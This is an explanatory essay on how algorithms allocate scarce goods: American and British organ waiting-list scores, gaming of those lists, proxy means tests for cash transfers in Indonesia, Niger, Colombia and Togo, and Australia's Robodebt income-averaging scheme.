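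Britain has a single national scheme, and NHS Blood and Transplant's policy is that all centres should follow the same allocation criteria. Between 2021 and 2025, patients at all 24 of the country's living-donor kidney centres received transplants through the scheme. Participation was far wider than on the American platforms, but it is unclear from this figure whether any centre first matches its easiest pairs itself.

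## Waiting lists for organs from deceased donors

A living donor in an exchange gives up a kidney so that a particular person can have one, but someone who agrees to donate after death doesn't know who will receive the organs, and the family gets nothing in return. Transplant authorities choose the recipients from a waiting list, which a computer ranks again for each organ.

### Ranking patients for one American kidney

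OPTN, the national network of transplant hospitals and organ procurement organisations, writes the American rules for allocating organs. Its rulebook, OPTN (2024), sets the current kidney allocation points, and HRSA's *Policies*, a log of amendments, shows no later change to them.

For each kidney, the computer sorts compatible patients into a fixed order of classes, then ranks the patients in each class by points. Patients earn one point for each year of waiting. An adult's waiting time starts with dialysis, or earlier if the patient is on the list and has kidney function of 20 millilitres a minute or less.

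Patients also get points based on the share of donors their antibodies rule out. They get two points if they have no mismatch with the donor on the tissue marker DR, one point if they have a single mismatch, and four points if they have donated an organ. Up to 250 nautical miles from the donor's hospital, the points for distance are 2 − (2/250) × *distance*. Beyond that, they restart at four and fall to zero at 2,500 nautical miles.

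Suppose a kidney of middling quality (a KDPI of 50) becomes available. Four adults have the donor's blood type.

| Patient | Years waiting | Donors ruled out by antibodies | DR mismatches | Distance (nautical miles) | Points | Place in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 5 | 0% | 1 | 50 | 5 + 0 + 1 + 1.6 = 7.6 | 3rd |
| H | 3 | 87% | 2 | 100 | 3 + 4.05 + 0 + 1.2 = 8.25 | 2nd |
| J | 7 | 0% | 1 | 1,000 | 7 + 0 + 1 + 2.67 = 10.67 | 4th |
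| K, a former kidney donor | 1 | 0% | 1 | 200 | 1 + 4 + 1 + 0.4 = 6.4 | 1st |

K has the fewest points but comes first, because former living donors within 250 miles rank ahead of the general local class. J has the most points but comes last, because J is too far away to be in any local class. Points determine only the order of G and H, and H comes ahead because H's antibodies earn more points than G's two extra years. A patient anywhere in the country whose antibodies rule out practically every donor would come ahead of all four, with 202.1 points for the antibodies alone. Such patients may never be offered another kidney they can accept.

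Adults with the best Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) scores get priority over other adults for the best fifth of kidneys, but they rank behind the patients who are hardest to match, former donors, children and medical emergencies. Lower scores are better, and age affects the score most. For a patient without diabetes, each year past 25 adds 0.047 to the raw score, so being 65 adds 1.88, while 20 years of dialysis add 0.96.

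### The British liver score

Britain ranks most liver patients with a predictive model. Until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre picked the patient it thought needed the organ most, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with one national ranking for livers from brain-dead donors.

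The ranking uses the Transplant Benefit Score, which draws on 21 characteristics of the patient and seven of the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the patient's estimated five-year survival with the particular liver on offer minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Statisticians fitted one model for each estimate, using data from past British patients. Allen and colleagues then simulated allocation on a separate group of patients.

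A patient's score changes with every donor, so no patient has a fixed place in line. Suppose the models predict that a 30-year-old would live 3.6 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with a particular donor's liver, while a 62-year-old would live 2.0 without a transplant and 4.2 with that liver. The older patient would gain 2.2 years and the younger one 1.0, so the older patient gets the offer. The younger patient might live for decades with the liver, but the score only counts the first five years.

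Livers moved from younger to older patients after the scheme began. Death rates on the list became more equal across ages, and short-term deaths fell. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the scheme's aims as more life-years and fewer deaths on the list, so the fall in deaths meets one of these aims. Whether the shift towards older patients is fair depends on the five-year limit, which people chose and data could not have settled.

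### How the United States rewrote its kidney rules

American reformers considered a similar score for kidneys and rejected it. Before 2014, kidneys went largely to whoever had been on the list longest. OPTN (2013) blamed these rules for needless repeat transplants, discarded kidneys, and access that varied with blood type and location. A 25-year-old could get a kidney that would fail within years, while a 75-year-old got one that would still be working when she died.

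David Robinson, a scholar of technology policy, reconstructed the reform from interviews and unpublished archives in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Stanford HAI's summary of the book describes patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates collaborating and compromising between 2004 and 2014.

The first serious draft was a score called Life Years From Transplant. Like the British score, it subtracted a patient's predicted survival without a transplant from predicted survival with one, but it did so over a whole lifetime. It was expected to produce a large gain in years of life, and it favoured the young. Critics objected that older patients would lose their chance and that patients could not easily check a prediction about themselves. The kidney committee dropped it.

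In 2011 the committee proposed a simpler plan. The best 20 per cent of kidneys would go first to the 20 per cent of patients with the longest predicted survival, and the rest would go first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal civil rights officials advised that matching by age would break the law against age discrimination, so the committee dropped that part too.

The Kidney Transplantation Committee's 2012 proposal was the draft the board adopted, in 2013. It kept the rule for the best kidneys, counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, replaced a crude antibody bonus with a sliding scale, and made some type A kidneys available to patients with type B blood. It took effect on 4 December 2014, after more than a decade of debate and planning, according to Data & Society, a research institute that hosted a talk by Robinson.

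Simulation mattered as much as the public meetings. For each draft, analysts used data on past donors and patients to forecast how many transplants each group would gain or lose, so a 60-year-old could see how much younger patients would gain at her expense. The committee settled on a design that was forecast to add more than 8,000 years of life annually, though this was less than the maximum possible gain. Robinson presents the process as a rare working example of the participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing that scholars recommend for high-stakes software.

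The example is limited because the people who commented were mostly professionals and patients already in the transplant system. Patients without a transplant referral had little reason to follow a dispute about the order of a list they were not on.

### Race in the kidney-function formula

The reform also kept a calculation that delayed Black patients. Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In the studies behind the standard formulas, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function, so the formulas multiplied Black patients' estimates by about 1.16 or 1.21, depending on the version.

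Patients who are not on dialysis begin to accrue waiting time for a kidney when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. The multiplier raised Black patients' estimates, so their waiting time started later. For example, the smaller multiplier raises an estimate of 18 to 20.9, which is too high to qualify. The unadjusted estimate has to fall to about 17.2 before waiting time starts. If a Black patient loses two units of function a year, that happens 1.4 years later than it would for a white patient with the same blood test results.

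OPTN has required race-neutral formulas since 27 July 2022 and has had a procedure for restoring lost waiting time since 5 January 2023. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues in which 21,119 candidates had received corrections by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, according to American Kidney Fund's *New Study Confirms Progress Made in Transplant Equity* (2026). That gain is worth 1.7 points, which would have put G ahead of H in the example.

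Khazanchi's team analysed 181,314 candidates and linked the policy to higher transplant rates among Black patients. A commentator in ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* added that other groups' transplants had not fallen. This was easier to achieve because the total number of transplants was growing. With a fixed supply, more transplants for one group would mean fewer for others. The same commentator thought getting onto the list remained the main obstacle, and the policy does not help people who were never listed.

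Race also affected the rating of donors. Until 31 October 2024, the KDPI gave a kidney a worse score if the donor was Black.

### Doctors who game the list

Patients can do little to change their rank, but doctors can influence it because they supply the data and choose the treatment. Some doctors once listed fetuses to build up waiting time, exploiting a rule that counted it from registration. Under the current kidney rules, the start of an adult's waiting time depends on illness, but for anyone who joins the list before 18, waiting time still starts at registration, whatever the state of their kidneys.

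Germany had the most damaging case. In July 2012, reports emerged that a surgeon at Göttingen's university hospital had falsified liver patients' records, and auditors later found systematic manipulation at Leipzig, Munich and Münster too. German livers went by the MELD score, which estimates the risk of dying within three months from three blood values:

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

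INR measures how slowly the blood clots. The formula treats a patient on dialysis as having a creatinine of 4, because dialysis lowers the measured level. A false report of dialysis could therefore add 9.57 × ln(4), or about 13 points, to the score of a patient with a normal creatinine of 1. If that patient had a bilirubin of 5 and an INR of 1.8, the score would rise from 19 to 32, placing the patient ahead of people much closer to death.

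The German organ procurement foundation counted 1,200 deceased donors in 2011, 1,046 in 2012 and 876 in 2013, a fall of 27 per cent in two years. At around three organs per donor, that meant nearly a thousand fewer organs a year. Donor numbers had already fallen between 2010 and 2011, before the scandal that many people blamed for the decline. In 2018, Kevin Schulte and colleagues published an analysis of hospital records showing that the number of possible donors rose by about 14 per cent between 2010 and 2015, while hospitals reported fewer of them to the foundation. The donor figures alone don't show whether the scandal discouraged doctors and nurses as well as families, or whether hospitals reported fewer donors for other reasons, such as a lack of staff or money.

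A court acquitted the Göttingen surgeon of attempted manslaughter in 2015. By then, parliament had made falsifying transplant data a crime.

American heart doctors could raise a patient's priority through the choice of treatment, without falsifying anything. In October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) replaced three urgency levels with six and put many patients on temporary support devices near the top. A patient with a balloon pump, which doctors thread into the aorta to help the heart, generally qualified for the second level. A stable patient living at home with a permanent pump usually fell to the fourth. Early studies of the national registry found that the share of heart recipients with a temporary device at transplant rose from roughly one in ten before the change to four in ten after it.

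Part of that rise was intended, because the rule sent more hearts to patients who already needed such devices. But balloon pumps also became more common among patients joining the list, which a change in who gets hearts doesn't explain. Doctors may have been using the pumps to move patients up the list, which would put those patients at risk of bleeding, infection and stroke. According to HRSA, new second-level criteria for these devices apply from 10 September 2025 and generally require doctors to show that drugs have failed first.

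### Organs offered out of order

Organ procurement organisations can also bypass the ranking. In the spring of 2024, Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan who had spent nearly a decade on the list, was first in line for an excellent kidney. It went to a man 3,557 places below him, who had waited less than six months. The New York Times reported the case in an investigation that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished as *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025).

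The procurement organisation had used an open offer, which lets a chosen hospital put the organ into any of its patients. Organisations once bypassed the waiting list like this only as a last resort, for organs that would otherwise go to waste. About one in 45 transplanted organs was allocated out of sequence in 2018, and nearly one in five by 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*. For kidneys from deceased donors, the 2024 figure was 4,595, or 22.6 per cent, according to ConsultantLive's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*

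Organ procurement organisations say they skip patients on the waiting list to save organs that doctors keep refusing. A kidney loses quality as the hours pass. Federal regulators had begun grading the organisations on how many organs they placed, while hospitals, which regulators judge on patient survival, turned many organs down.

Several findings count against this defence. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that the median point at which organisations abandoned the list moved from the 393rd place to the 28th, so many gave up before they had evidence that a kidney was hard to place. The Times found that 37 per cent of the kidneys allocated out of sequence in 2024 were of above-average quality. The share of organs discarded also rose as out-of-sequence allocation spread, but this is weaker evidence because the organisations were also recovering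 organs from older and sicker donors, more of which would have gone to waste anyway.

Skipping the list also changed who got organs. White patients made up 39 per cent of the waiting list but received 46 per cent of all transplants in 2024, and 50 per cent of those where organisations skipped patients. About 80 per cent of donated hearts went to patients sick enough to be in hospital, but less than 40 per cent of hearts given out of order did. The Times counted more than 1,200 people who died over five years after an organisation had skipped them near the top of a list. Nobody knows how many would have lived if they had been offered the organ, since their doctors might have declined it.

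On 21 February 2025, the health secretary ordered a plan to stop the practice, and OPTN supplied one the next month (OPTN, 2025). HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) describes new compliance reports on all 55 procurement organisations. HRSA also launched a public dashboard of skipped patients and paused work on "continuous distribution", a plan to replace the classes with a single score. Under that plan, J in the worked example would no longer lose simply for living outside a circle on a map.

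Closer checks found other differences between the official list and how it worked in practice. In December 2025 HRSA (2025) described a hospital that had set the acceptable donor age for four heart patients at 98 to 99, so that they could receive no offers. In another letter that month, HRSA (2025) objected that procurement organisations were changing a patient's recorded "yes" to "no" when the organ went to a backup candidate. Researchers who used those records to audit the list would wrongly count the patient as having refused.

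Out-of-sequence allocations have fallen since 2025, according to early data in the OPTN board's April meeting summary (OPTN, 2026). The board is developing a fast track for hard-to-place kidneys so that organisations can place them lawfully when time is short.

Some of the fixes have been made without first holding the kind of consultation that produced the kidney rules. Early in 2026 the board changed the lung rules by emergency action, with public comment to follow within six months. In a letter from the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), patient groups protested that the lung committee's unanimous recommendations appeared to have been overridden, and that the problem of out-of-order lung allocation had largely resolved itself.

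### Why the public's trust affects supply

The supply of organs from deceased donors depends on people who are mostly not on any waiting list and lose nothing by refusing. They can decline to register as donors, and in the United States relatives decide for those who never registered. By contrast, if a family leaves because it dislikes its school match, the school still has the seat.

Public acceptance therefore affects how much good a ranking can do. A rule that gains 5 per cent more years of life from each organ produces no overall gain if it deters 5 per cent of donors, since 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1.

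In July 2025 the press reported that staff in Kentucky had prepared a man for organ removal although he showed signs of life. Donate Life America, the charity that runs the national donor registry, counted an average of 170 people a day removing themselves in the following week, ten times the rate a year earlier. This is the one direct measure of people leaving, but it excludes state registries, where most Americans sign up. Even so, the number is tiny compared with the roughly 170 million registered donors, and refusals by bereaved families could matter more.

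The government is still dealing with the safety failures behind that surge, and in August 2026 it moved to end the federal role of the procurement organisation serving Kentucky (HRSA, 2026). A family in a hospital may not distinguish between doubts about how doctors treat donors and doubts about who gets the organs.

*Kidney Transplants Drop Amid Increased Organ Donation Oversight* (Stieber, 2026) reports that kidney transplants fell by only 116 in 2025, to 28,377. A rise in living donation partly offset the fall in kidneys from deceased donors. *Trust Issues in Kidney Transplants* (San Bernardino American News, 2026) argues that the decline hurts Black communities most. If so, lost trust could undo some of what Black patients regained through the waiting-time correction.

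### What the public would prioritise

The official rules match public opinion on some points. In 2010 Allison Tong and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of public preferences on allocating organs, with about 5,500 respondents. People cared about getting the most benefit from an organ, urgency, waiting time, and giving the young a chance at a full life. The American kidney system gives points for waiting time, and its priority classes favour children. Urgency counts for less with kidneys because dialysis can keep most patients alive.

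People seem less keen than planners on maximising benefit. In the 1990s Peter Ubel and George Loewenstein asked people to divide livers between two groups of children, one with better odds of survival. Many wouldn't give all the livers to that group, even though doing so would have saved more children. The kidney committee's move away from Life Years From Transplant fits this preference better than the British liver score does.

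The sharpest disagreement is over whether a patient's character should count. Tong's review found that some people would also consider a patient's social value or blame patients for their own illness. In a British survey that James Neuberger and colleagues published in 1998, the public gave low priority to patients whose drinking had damaged their livers. The American kidney system bases no points on conduct, except the four it gives to people who have donated an organ. The British liver models use the type of liver disease, but only to predict survival.

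Blame has influenced allocation before patients receive a score. Many liver centres long required heavy drinkers to stay sober for six months before joining the list, partly on medical grounds that researchers have since disputed. Some patients died before the six months were up.

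## Poverty scores and who gets cash assistance

A transplant centre can measure how well a patient's kidneys work, but a government that wants to pay poor households usually can't measure how poor they are. In developing countries, most of these households farm or work informally and have no payslips or tax records. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that a common solution is the proxy means test. Pakistan's poverty score uses this method.

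### How a proxy means test works

Statisticians start with a survey that records each household's consumption and facts a visitor could check, such as the type of roof, the land and the schooling of the household head. They use regression to find the weights that best predict consumption from those facts. Interviewers then go door to door and record only the checkable facts, and a computer applies the weights. Households whose predicted consumption is below a cut-off qualify.

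Here is a small formula with invented weights. It predicts consumption in dollars per person per day, and the cut-off is 2 dollars:

predicted consumption = 1.00 + 0.60 (if the roof is tiled) + 0.30 × hectares of land + 0.05 × years of schooling

| Household | Roof | Land (hectares) | Schooling (years) | Predicted consumption | Actual consumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Thatch | 1 | 2 | 1.00 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 1.40 | 1.50 | Paid, correctly |
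| M | Tiles | 1 | 8 | 1.00 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 2.30 | 1.40 | Refused, though poor |
| N | Thatch | 0 | 6 | 1.00 + 0.30 = 1.30 | 2.60 | Paid, though not poor |

Household M is the poorest of the three. Its main earner fell ill last year and the family now eats less, but it still has its roof, field and schooling. Even if it sold the field, the prediction would fall only to 2.00, which is not below the cut-off. A formula like this reflects a household's long-run standard of living and misses recent misfortune.

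Real formulas use many more facts and still make many mistakes. The Indonesian government built one from 49 indicators, with separate weights for each district, and it explained on average 48 per cent of the variation in consumption.

### Indonesia: a formula, a meeting or both

Indonesia's national cash programme, launched in 2005, drew up its lists of recipients with the help of neighbourhood leaders and a proxy means test. The World Bank estimated that it missed 47 per cent of the poor households it was meant to reach. People protested about the lists, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in the programme.

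The government's statistics bureau then worked with economists on an experiment, reported in *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012). They randomly assigned 640 neighbourhoods, averaging 54 households each, to one of three ways of choosing who would get a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. In the first group, a formula chose the recipients. In the second, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest by pinning name cards along a string, and the poorest got the money. In the third, a hybrid, residents ranked everyone and the government then applied the formula to the households near the bottom.

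The researchers had already measured household consumption, so they could count a mistake whenever a household consuming less than about $2 per person per day (adjusted for local prices) got nothing, or one consuming more was paid. Afterwards they posted the list of recipients beside a box for anonymous complaints.

| | Formula | Meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly paid or wrongly left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
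| Residents' average satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | 3.04 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Residents who said the list missed a poor household | 57% | 38% | 59% |
| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Complaints in the box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the neighbourhood head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The formula was slightly more accurate, mostly because it made fewer mistakes about households close to the cut-off. Among the very poorest, the meetings did at least as well. In a simulation of a larger monthly payment, the formula reduced the poverty rate from 33.9 to 31.5 per cent and the meetings reduced it to 32.0 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

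The design probably understates how well a formula can work. Residents can rank their neighbours but can't compare them with people in other places, so the researchers fixed the number of recipients in each neighbourhood in advance. They estimate that a formula free to move money between neighbourhoods would have beaten the meetings by about six percentage points instead of three.

Villagers preferred the meetings by a wide margin on nearly every measure. Their answers come only from Central Java, one of the three provinces, but the neighbourhood heads' answers and the complaints left in boxes came from all three and showed the same preference.

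### Why people preferred the less accurate method

The experiment gives little support to the idea that people were happier because they had a say. In half of the neighbourhoods that held meetings, the organisers invited everyone, and 48 per cent of households attended. In the other half, they admitted at most seven people, chosen by the neighbourhood head, and residents were just as satisfied even though most of them had not attended.

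Alatas and colleagues think it was enough to know that local people had made the decision. A second explanation is that the meetings produced a better list by residents' own standards. The researchers had asked households to rank one another in private, and the meetings matched these rankings much more closely than the formula did (a correlation of 0.75, against 0.51). The meetings also came closer to households' ratings of their own poverty. Residents considered a household's ability to earn as well as its current consumption, and they treated widows as poorer than their consumption suggested. The meetings were therefore less accurate only if consumption is the right measure of poverty, and residents seem to have thought it wasn't.

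To separate the two explanations, the researchers checked whether satisfaction depended on how closely a meeting's list resembled the formula's. It did not, which they took as a sign that the process mattered. But the check can't rule out the second explanation, because a list that differed from the formula's could match local ideas of poverty either well or badly.

There was no sign of favouritism, the usual worry about letting neighbours decide. Local leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to get money through a meeting than under the formula, whether or not consumption was taken into account. Tiredness may have been a bigger problem. The meetings took 1.7 hours on average, and households considered late seemed more likely to be misjudged than those considered at the start.

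### Niger: people who preferred the formula

In *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (2021), Patrick Premand and Pascale Schnitzer report a similar experiment inside Niger's national cash programme, with nearly the opposite result. They randomly assigned 318 villages to one of three methods: a proxy means test, a formula that predicted food shortages, or selection by the community. In the community villages, residents elected three committees of five people. Each committee ranked the households separately, and the programme averaged the rankings. Recipients got about $17 a month for two years.

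The proxy means test chose poorer households than the committees did. Of the households it chose, 93 per cent were below the poverty line, compared with 85 per cent of those the committees chose. The committees did no better than chance, since 85 per cent of the households they passed over were also poor. They did as well as formulas in villages with large differences in wealth but much worse where everyone was about equally poor, presumably because neighbours there could see little difference between households.

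About 81 per cent of people said they were very satisfied, whichever method their village had used. Among recipients the figure was 99 per cent, compared with 65 per cent among those who got nothing. The method made a difference only to non-recipients. When Premand and Schnitzer asked them whether the programme should use the same method again, 65 per cent said yes where a committee had chosen the recipients, about 75 per cent where the proxy means test had, and 79 per cent where the food formula had.

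These people seem to have preferred the formula because nobody they knew could manipulate it, even though they did not think it was more accurate. In villages with the proxy means test, 47 per cent of those who got nothing said the list included somebody who wasn't poor, compared with 31 per cent in the committee villages. Almost half of respondents thought committee members tried to benefit themselves. At the same level of poverty, a committee member's household was in fact 12 percentage points more likely to get the money than another household. Respondents who suspected committee members of this were also less keen to use committees again.

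The two experiments suggest that people accept a local decision when they trust the neighbours who make it. The amount of money may explain some of the difference. A place on the list was worth about $3 in Indonesia and over $400 in Niger, and the larger sum gives committee members more reason to cheat and everyone else more reason to suspect them. Neither experiment varied the payment, so this is a guess. The small size of Niger's committees is a less likely cause, because Indonesians were content with meetings of seven.

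Public silence is weak evidence that people accept how recipients were chosen. In an earlier version of the paper, Premand and Schnitzer (2018) describe assemblies at which villagers could object to the lists. The villagers approved over 99 per cent of the names, though fieldworkers' accounts suggest that people held back from disagreeing in public. Open conflict can come later. The same paper cites work by Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah, who linked Indonesia's earlier national programme to more crime and weaker community ties.

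### Colombia: officials who learned the formula

A formula keeps neighbours from favouring themselves, but people still have to collect the answers it uses. Colombia began scoring households in 1994 through a census of the poor known as SISBEN. Each family got a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, while municipalities ran the interviews and entered the data.

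In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people. Until 1997 many residents believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews jumped before local elections. Some time after July 1997 the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials and handed it out as a pamphlet. From 1998 many more families scored just below the cut-off of 47 than just above it, and this gap grew over the following years. National household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no such gap.

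Most of the cheating was done by falsifying interview answers. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, they nearly always got the official score, so few people had typed in a lower number. But they found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same town and month, and 97 per cent of them had scores below 47. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31 and identical answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor had signed off the interviews.

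The step at 47 was larger where the race for mayor was closer, which fits the idea that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. Families also reportedly hid belongings or borrowed children for the interview, but a family can't arrange for thousands of strangers to give the same answers, so officials must have done much of the manipulation. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, put the cost at 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget, citing Camacho and Conover's published figures.

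Households sometimes misreport what they own. When Indonesia added a question about flat-screen televisions to its census for targeting aid, people reported 16 per cent fewer in a later survey. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found no fall in television sales, so people had probably hidden their sets from the interviewer rather than bought fewer.

### Should governments publish the formula?

The argument for keeping the formula secret is that people can't tailor their answers to rules they don't know. But Household M can't point out a mistake about its roof if it doesn't know that roofs affect its score, and European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. A secret formula can also leak to some people and not others. In Colombia, the officials who entered the data had the formula in a pamphlet, while many residents were still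 unsure what made them eligible.

Björkegren and colleagues looked for a formula that would still work after everyone had seen it. They estimate how hard each behaviour is to fake and give less weight to the easy ones. A simplified version of their model shows why this helps. Suppose a score adds β points for each unit of some behaviour, each point is worth one shilling, and changing the behaviour by *d* units costs a person (*c*/2) × *d*² shillings. The person gains most by choosing *d* = β/*c*, which adds β²/*c* false points to the score. Halving β cuts the false points to a quarter but only halves the points that come from honest differences between people.

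Faking a poverty score is easier for some people than for others, so the score partly measures who is good at faking. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would gain the same number of false points and the ranking would stay the same.

They tested the method on 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded how people used their phones. First they paid people to change particular phone habits, to find out how hard each one was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and a simple average was easier to change than a measure of how much someone's calls varied in length. Then they offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners based on their phone use. Telling people how the formula worked made ordinary models 23 per cent less accurate on average, but made the robust models only about 8 per cent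 less accurate.

The researchers have since renamed the paper *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), a more accurate title given the 8 per cent loss. The experiment covered only cheating by the people being scored. A robust formula would not have stopped Colombia's officials, who could enter any answers they liked, including ones that families would find hard to fake.

The risk in publishing a formula depends largely on who controls the answers. If applicants control them, a government can choose facts that are hard to fake, or check a sample of homes. If local officials control them, it would help more to have someone else enter the data and to publish the results, as the Indonesian experiment did with its lists and complaint boxes. A shorter formula may also be safer. Paul Niehaus and colleagues, cited by Björkegren and colleagues, found that where officials are corrupt, adding more indicators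 of poverty can make targeting worse, because outsiders find it harder to check who is eligible.

Another way to choose recipients is to have people apply and then check whether they qualify. An evaluation report by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, also called *Targeting the poor*, describes a later Indonesian trial of this method across 600 villages. The method found poorer recipients than a proxy means test of everyone and cost less to run. Better-off people have less reason to give up their time for a modest payment, though the effort of applying can also put off some of the poor.

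### Scoring people by their phones

Proxy means tests are also expensive. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) models a programme in Ethiopia in which interviewing one household costs $13 and a grant is worth $100, so eight interviews cost about as much as one more grant. But the programme can't tell which households are poor if it doesn't interview them.

In 2020, Togo set up an emergency cash programme called Novissi during the pandemic, but it had no registry of poor households. People applied and received the money by phone. For a later round, researchers surveyed several thousand people by phone to estimate how poor they were, and trained a model to predict this from phone companies' records of their calls, texts and mobile payments. The programme then paid the people in the poorest districts whom the model predicted to be poorest.

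Emily Aiken and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2022 that the model left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the government's other options, such as paying everyone in certain districts. It left out 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that rely on a full registry would have. The first comparison seems the right one for an emergency, since Togo could not have built a registry in time.

*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a further test in Afghanistan. A model that combined phone data with survey answers ranked a randomly chosen poor household below a randomly chosen better-off one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The review warns that the method misses households without phones, which may be the poorest.

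A single payment based on past calls is hard to game, because people made those calls before they knew anyone would score them. A permanent programme would lose this advantage. It could use habits that are hard to fake, as the Kenyan researchers did, but those are also the hardest to justify to someone who was turned down. Household M may think it unfair to lose the money because of its roof, but it can see how a roof relates to wealth. It would be much harder to persuade M that the varying length of its phone calls proves it isn't poor.

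## Automated decisions on benefit eligibility, debts and fraud

Besides using poverty formulas to decide which households join a programme, governments run automated checks on benefit applicants and recipients to confirm that they qualify, calculate overpayments and identify possible fraud. These checks have met stronger resistance than school matches or organ rankings. Australians sued over one scheme and won hundreds of millions of dollars, and a Dutch government resigned over another. Part of the reason may be that a false debt takes money a family has already spent on rent and food and implies that the family cheated, whereas a child with a bad lottery number goes to a less popular school.

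### Australia: a year's pay spread evenly

Australians who claim unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight falls as their earnings rise. Employers reported earnings to the tax office as a total for the year or for a period of work longer than a fortnight. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared the two sets of records in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. If the records did not match and the person did not send in payslips to explain why, the computer divided the tax total evenly between fortnights and recalculated the benefit, a method officials called income averaging.

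Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her tax record shows $26,000, and averaging spreads this into $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

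| While she was claiming | Earnings per fortnight | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fact | $0 | $500 | $6,500 |
| After averaging | $1,000 | 500 − 0.5 × 900 = $50 | $650 |

The computer would calculate that she owed $5,850, although she had reported everything correctly. The department also added a 10 per cent recovery fee to many debts, which would bring hers to $6,435.

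Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay. But people usually claim unemployment benefit because their pay has stopped, so the department was using the method on the people for whom it was least accurate. Before Robodebt, officials who found a mismatch could ask the employer for details. Under the scheme, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, for earnings as far back as 2010–11.

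The government unlawfully raised $1.73 billion in debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business) and collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023). Some people went without food to repay money they did not owe. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices later gave evidence to a public inquiry.

Many recipients challenged their debts, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions, and each ruling applied only to the person who had appealed. The department did not appeal its losses to a higher body, which could have ruled publicly against the method. Most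 recipients therefore could not know that others had won on the same point.

A case brought by Victoria Legal Aid led the department to concede in November 2019 that it had no valid basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court made a declaration to that effect. By then the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based on income averaging alone.

A class action followed, led by Katherine Prygodicz, a Sydney woman whom the government had twice pursued for more than $14,000. The 2020 settlement, often valued at $1.2 billion, consisted mostly of refunds and cancelled debts, with $112 million in compensation.

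In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. Its 2023 report, quoted in Information Age, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal". The commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes the scheme as a budget measure that relied heavily on averaging, which was inaccurate and inconsistent with social security law. The social services department's lawyers had warned of the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began.

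The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, the NACC reported that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). One was Mark Withnell, a senior official at the department that ran the scheme. According to Information Age, he intentionally misled officials in the other department while preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015. The NACC made no finding of corruption against Scott Morrison, the minister at the time and later prime minister (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*).

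The inquiry also reopened the issue of compensation, because it uncovered evidence that the earlier settlement had not taken into account. In June 2026 a judge approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. According to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the government expected to pay the victims before the end of 2026.

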